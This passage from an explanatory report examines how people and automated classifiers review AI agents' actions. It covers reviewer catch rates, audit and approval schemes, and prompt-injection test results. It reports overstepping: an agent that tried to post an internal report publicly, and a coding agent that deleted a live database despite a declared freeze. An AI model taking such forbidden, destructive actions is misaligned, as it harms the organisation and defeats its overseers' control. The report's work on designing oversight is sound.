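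The two agents need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs far more when reviewers succeed 80% of the time. The choice between two agents can therefore depend on how good the company's reviewers are. Across all 16 agents and 31 targets, lowering the assumed reviewer success rate from 90% to 80% raised average review from 53.0% of cases to 76.3%. At 80%, every case went to a person in 311 of the 496 combinations of agent and target.

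The assumed success rate is the share of reviewed answers that end up right, including those that were already right before review, so it differs from the share of errors a reviewer catches. Suppose 60% of the answers sent for review are already right, and the reviewer never spoils a right answer. To end up with 90% right, she has to catch and correct three quarters of the wrong ones ($0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.75 = 0.9$). If she caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about 65% would end up right. That would be too low for either agent, because at the thresholds already chosen, reviewers must succeed in at least 67.7% of cases for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. These minimums are probably the most useful numbers for a company, because it can check whether its own reviewers reach them.

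The calculation also uses the same success rate for reviewers whether they review 10% of cases or 70%. If reviewers succeed less often as their workload grows, a policy that sends more cases to review may need to send still more to offset the decline. Chatrath and colleagues recommend that future evaluations directly measure how often reviewers succeed and how long they take.

### Four ways to arrange review

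READY can compare many thresholds using saved runs, because the person steps in only after the agent has finished. If a person changes the plan or interrupts the agent, the agent's later actions change, so each such arrangement needs new runs. This makes it harder to compare approval of finished items with other ways of using people's time.

| Arrangement | Where it should help most | Main weakness | State of the evidence |
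|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every item | A few irreversible items | Attention falls as the number grows | Tested on an agent's commands, with low catch rates |
| Approve plans | A wrong goal or approach | Later mistakes aren't in the plan | Users reject many plans, but their catch rate is unknown |
| Audit a sample, within preset limits | Repeated faults that someone can undo | Misses most isolated faults | Advantage over approving every item is a hypothesis |
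| Record a judgement before seeing the machine's | Reviewers who defer to the machine | Takes more time | Tested for AI advice; a hypothesis for reviewers of agents' work |

A company could measure how many bad plans its reviewers catch by planting a flaw in some plans, such as a step that deletes data the task needs, and stopping those runs before the agent starts work.

For audits, Ghanem proposes that a named person first set limits on what the agent may do, which only people may widen. The agent acts within those limits without asking, but a supervisor can stop it, and people examine a sample of its actions afterwards. The organisation has to be able to undo the actions soon enough. For example, a security agent might block a suspicious internet address, provided the block expires automatically.

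Ghanem hypothesizes that when there are many actions, auditing a sample has a higher "effective catch rate" than requiring approval for each one. Whether this is plausible depends on whether the rate covers only the items examined or all of them. Suppose the hypothetical company audits a random 40 of its 400 items and catches 90% of the faults in that sample. Within the items examined, that is far better than reviewers who check every item and catch 42% of the faults. But the audit finds only 9% of all the faults, so reviewing every item does better unless its catch rate falls below 9%. That could happen, since the testers in Anthropic's study blocked only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, but it is a demanding condition.

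The audit is much more likely to catch a repeated fault. If the same fault affects 40 of the 400 items, the audit has about a 98% chance of finding at least one case, and the company can then look for the others. The chance is only 9% for a fault that affects one item, so audits are a poor way to protect a single irreversible payment.

Ghanem would consider his hypothesis refuted if the catch rate for approval of every item did not fall as volume rose. The hypothesis could also fail even if the rate did fall, because a drop from 60% to 40% would still leave approval finding more faults than a small audit. A fair test would plant the same errors under both arrangements and count how many of those errors people stopped, or reversed before they did harm.

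His framework also requires reviewers to form a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Experiments with cognitive forcing functions support this for people who take advice from AI. Ghanem cites a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to think it secure. That suggests people adopt a machine's assumptions, but the experiment didn't vary when they saw its answer. Ghanem predicts that the order of the verdicts makes a measurable difference to how much a reviewer's misses overlap with the machine's, but this is still untested.

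In final-output review, the company can't hide all of the machine's answer from the reviewer, because that answer is the product she is reviewing. But it can hide the other agents' approvals until she has recorded her own verdict. Hiding test results is riskier, because a failed test may be the best evidence she gets.

These arrangements can work together. Ghanem would have people approve actions one at a time when the harm would be serious or hard to undo and there is time for a proper review. He would use preset limits when a decision is needed faster than a person can make it and the company can undo the action or check it independently. The company should then use measured catch rates to adjust this division. If reviewers with enough time still miss most faults in one kind of payment, the company shouldn't count on their approval, and a fixed limit on the amount would protect it better.

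### Should automated checks replace approval?

The case for replacing people begins with Anthropic's experiment, in which the classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Anthropic also describes three incidents among its own staff that the classifier prevented. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In October 2026, the company announced that automatic checking would become the default in most of its Claude apps on several plans.

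The British AI safety company Apollo Research also tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it on others that Anthropic had not seen. Of these new attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% may be slightly too low, because it includes the attacks Anthropic used to improve the classifier.

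Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection by running each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checking. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks turned off, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the classifier. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that an automated check can reduce successful attacks. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Neither result compares an automated check with a human reviewer.

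Automated approval also saves time. Among the business customers that adopted it, users of automatic checking produced about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic, though they may already have been more productive. If automatic checking caused the increase, it also leaves more finished work for people to review, and the hypothetical company's reviewers would have about 86 seconds for each item instead of 108.

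The case against relies less on test results. An attacker who can fool one model may also be able to fool others built on similar data, including the ones that check it. Ghanem therefore wants people to remain able to stop the agents without depending on those models. He also repeats Bainbridge's warning about loss of skill. These arguments don't require a person to approve every action, and Ghanem favours automation where actions are reversible and an independent check exists.

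He describes a 2025 accident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions declaring a freeze on changes. The company behind the agent recovered the data from a backup. It then separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes and added a planning-only mode. A person approving each command might have stopped the deletion, but denying the agent access to live data would have stopped it without relying on a reviewer who could get tired.

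The two sides largely agree about the most serious actions. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, because its classifier doesn't eliminate risk. Automatic checking could make that advice easier to follow by removing most routine prompts, so that users are more likely to notice the ones that remain. But it could also lead users to assume that the classifier has already caught anything dangerous. Anthropic's experiment can't show which effect is stronger, because its testers approved commands one after another and never reviewed a rare, serious change that the classifier had passed.
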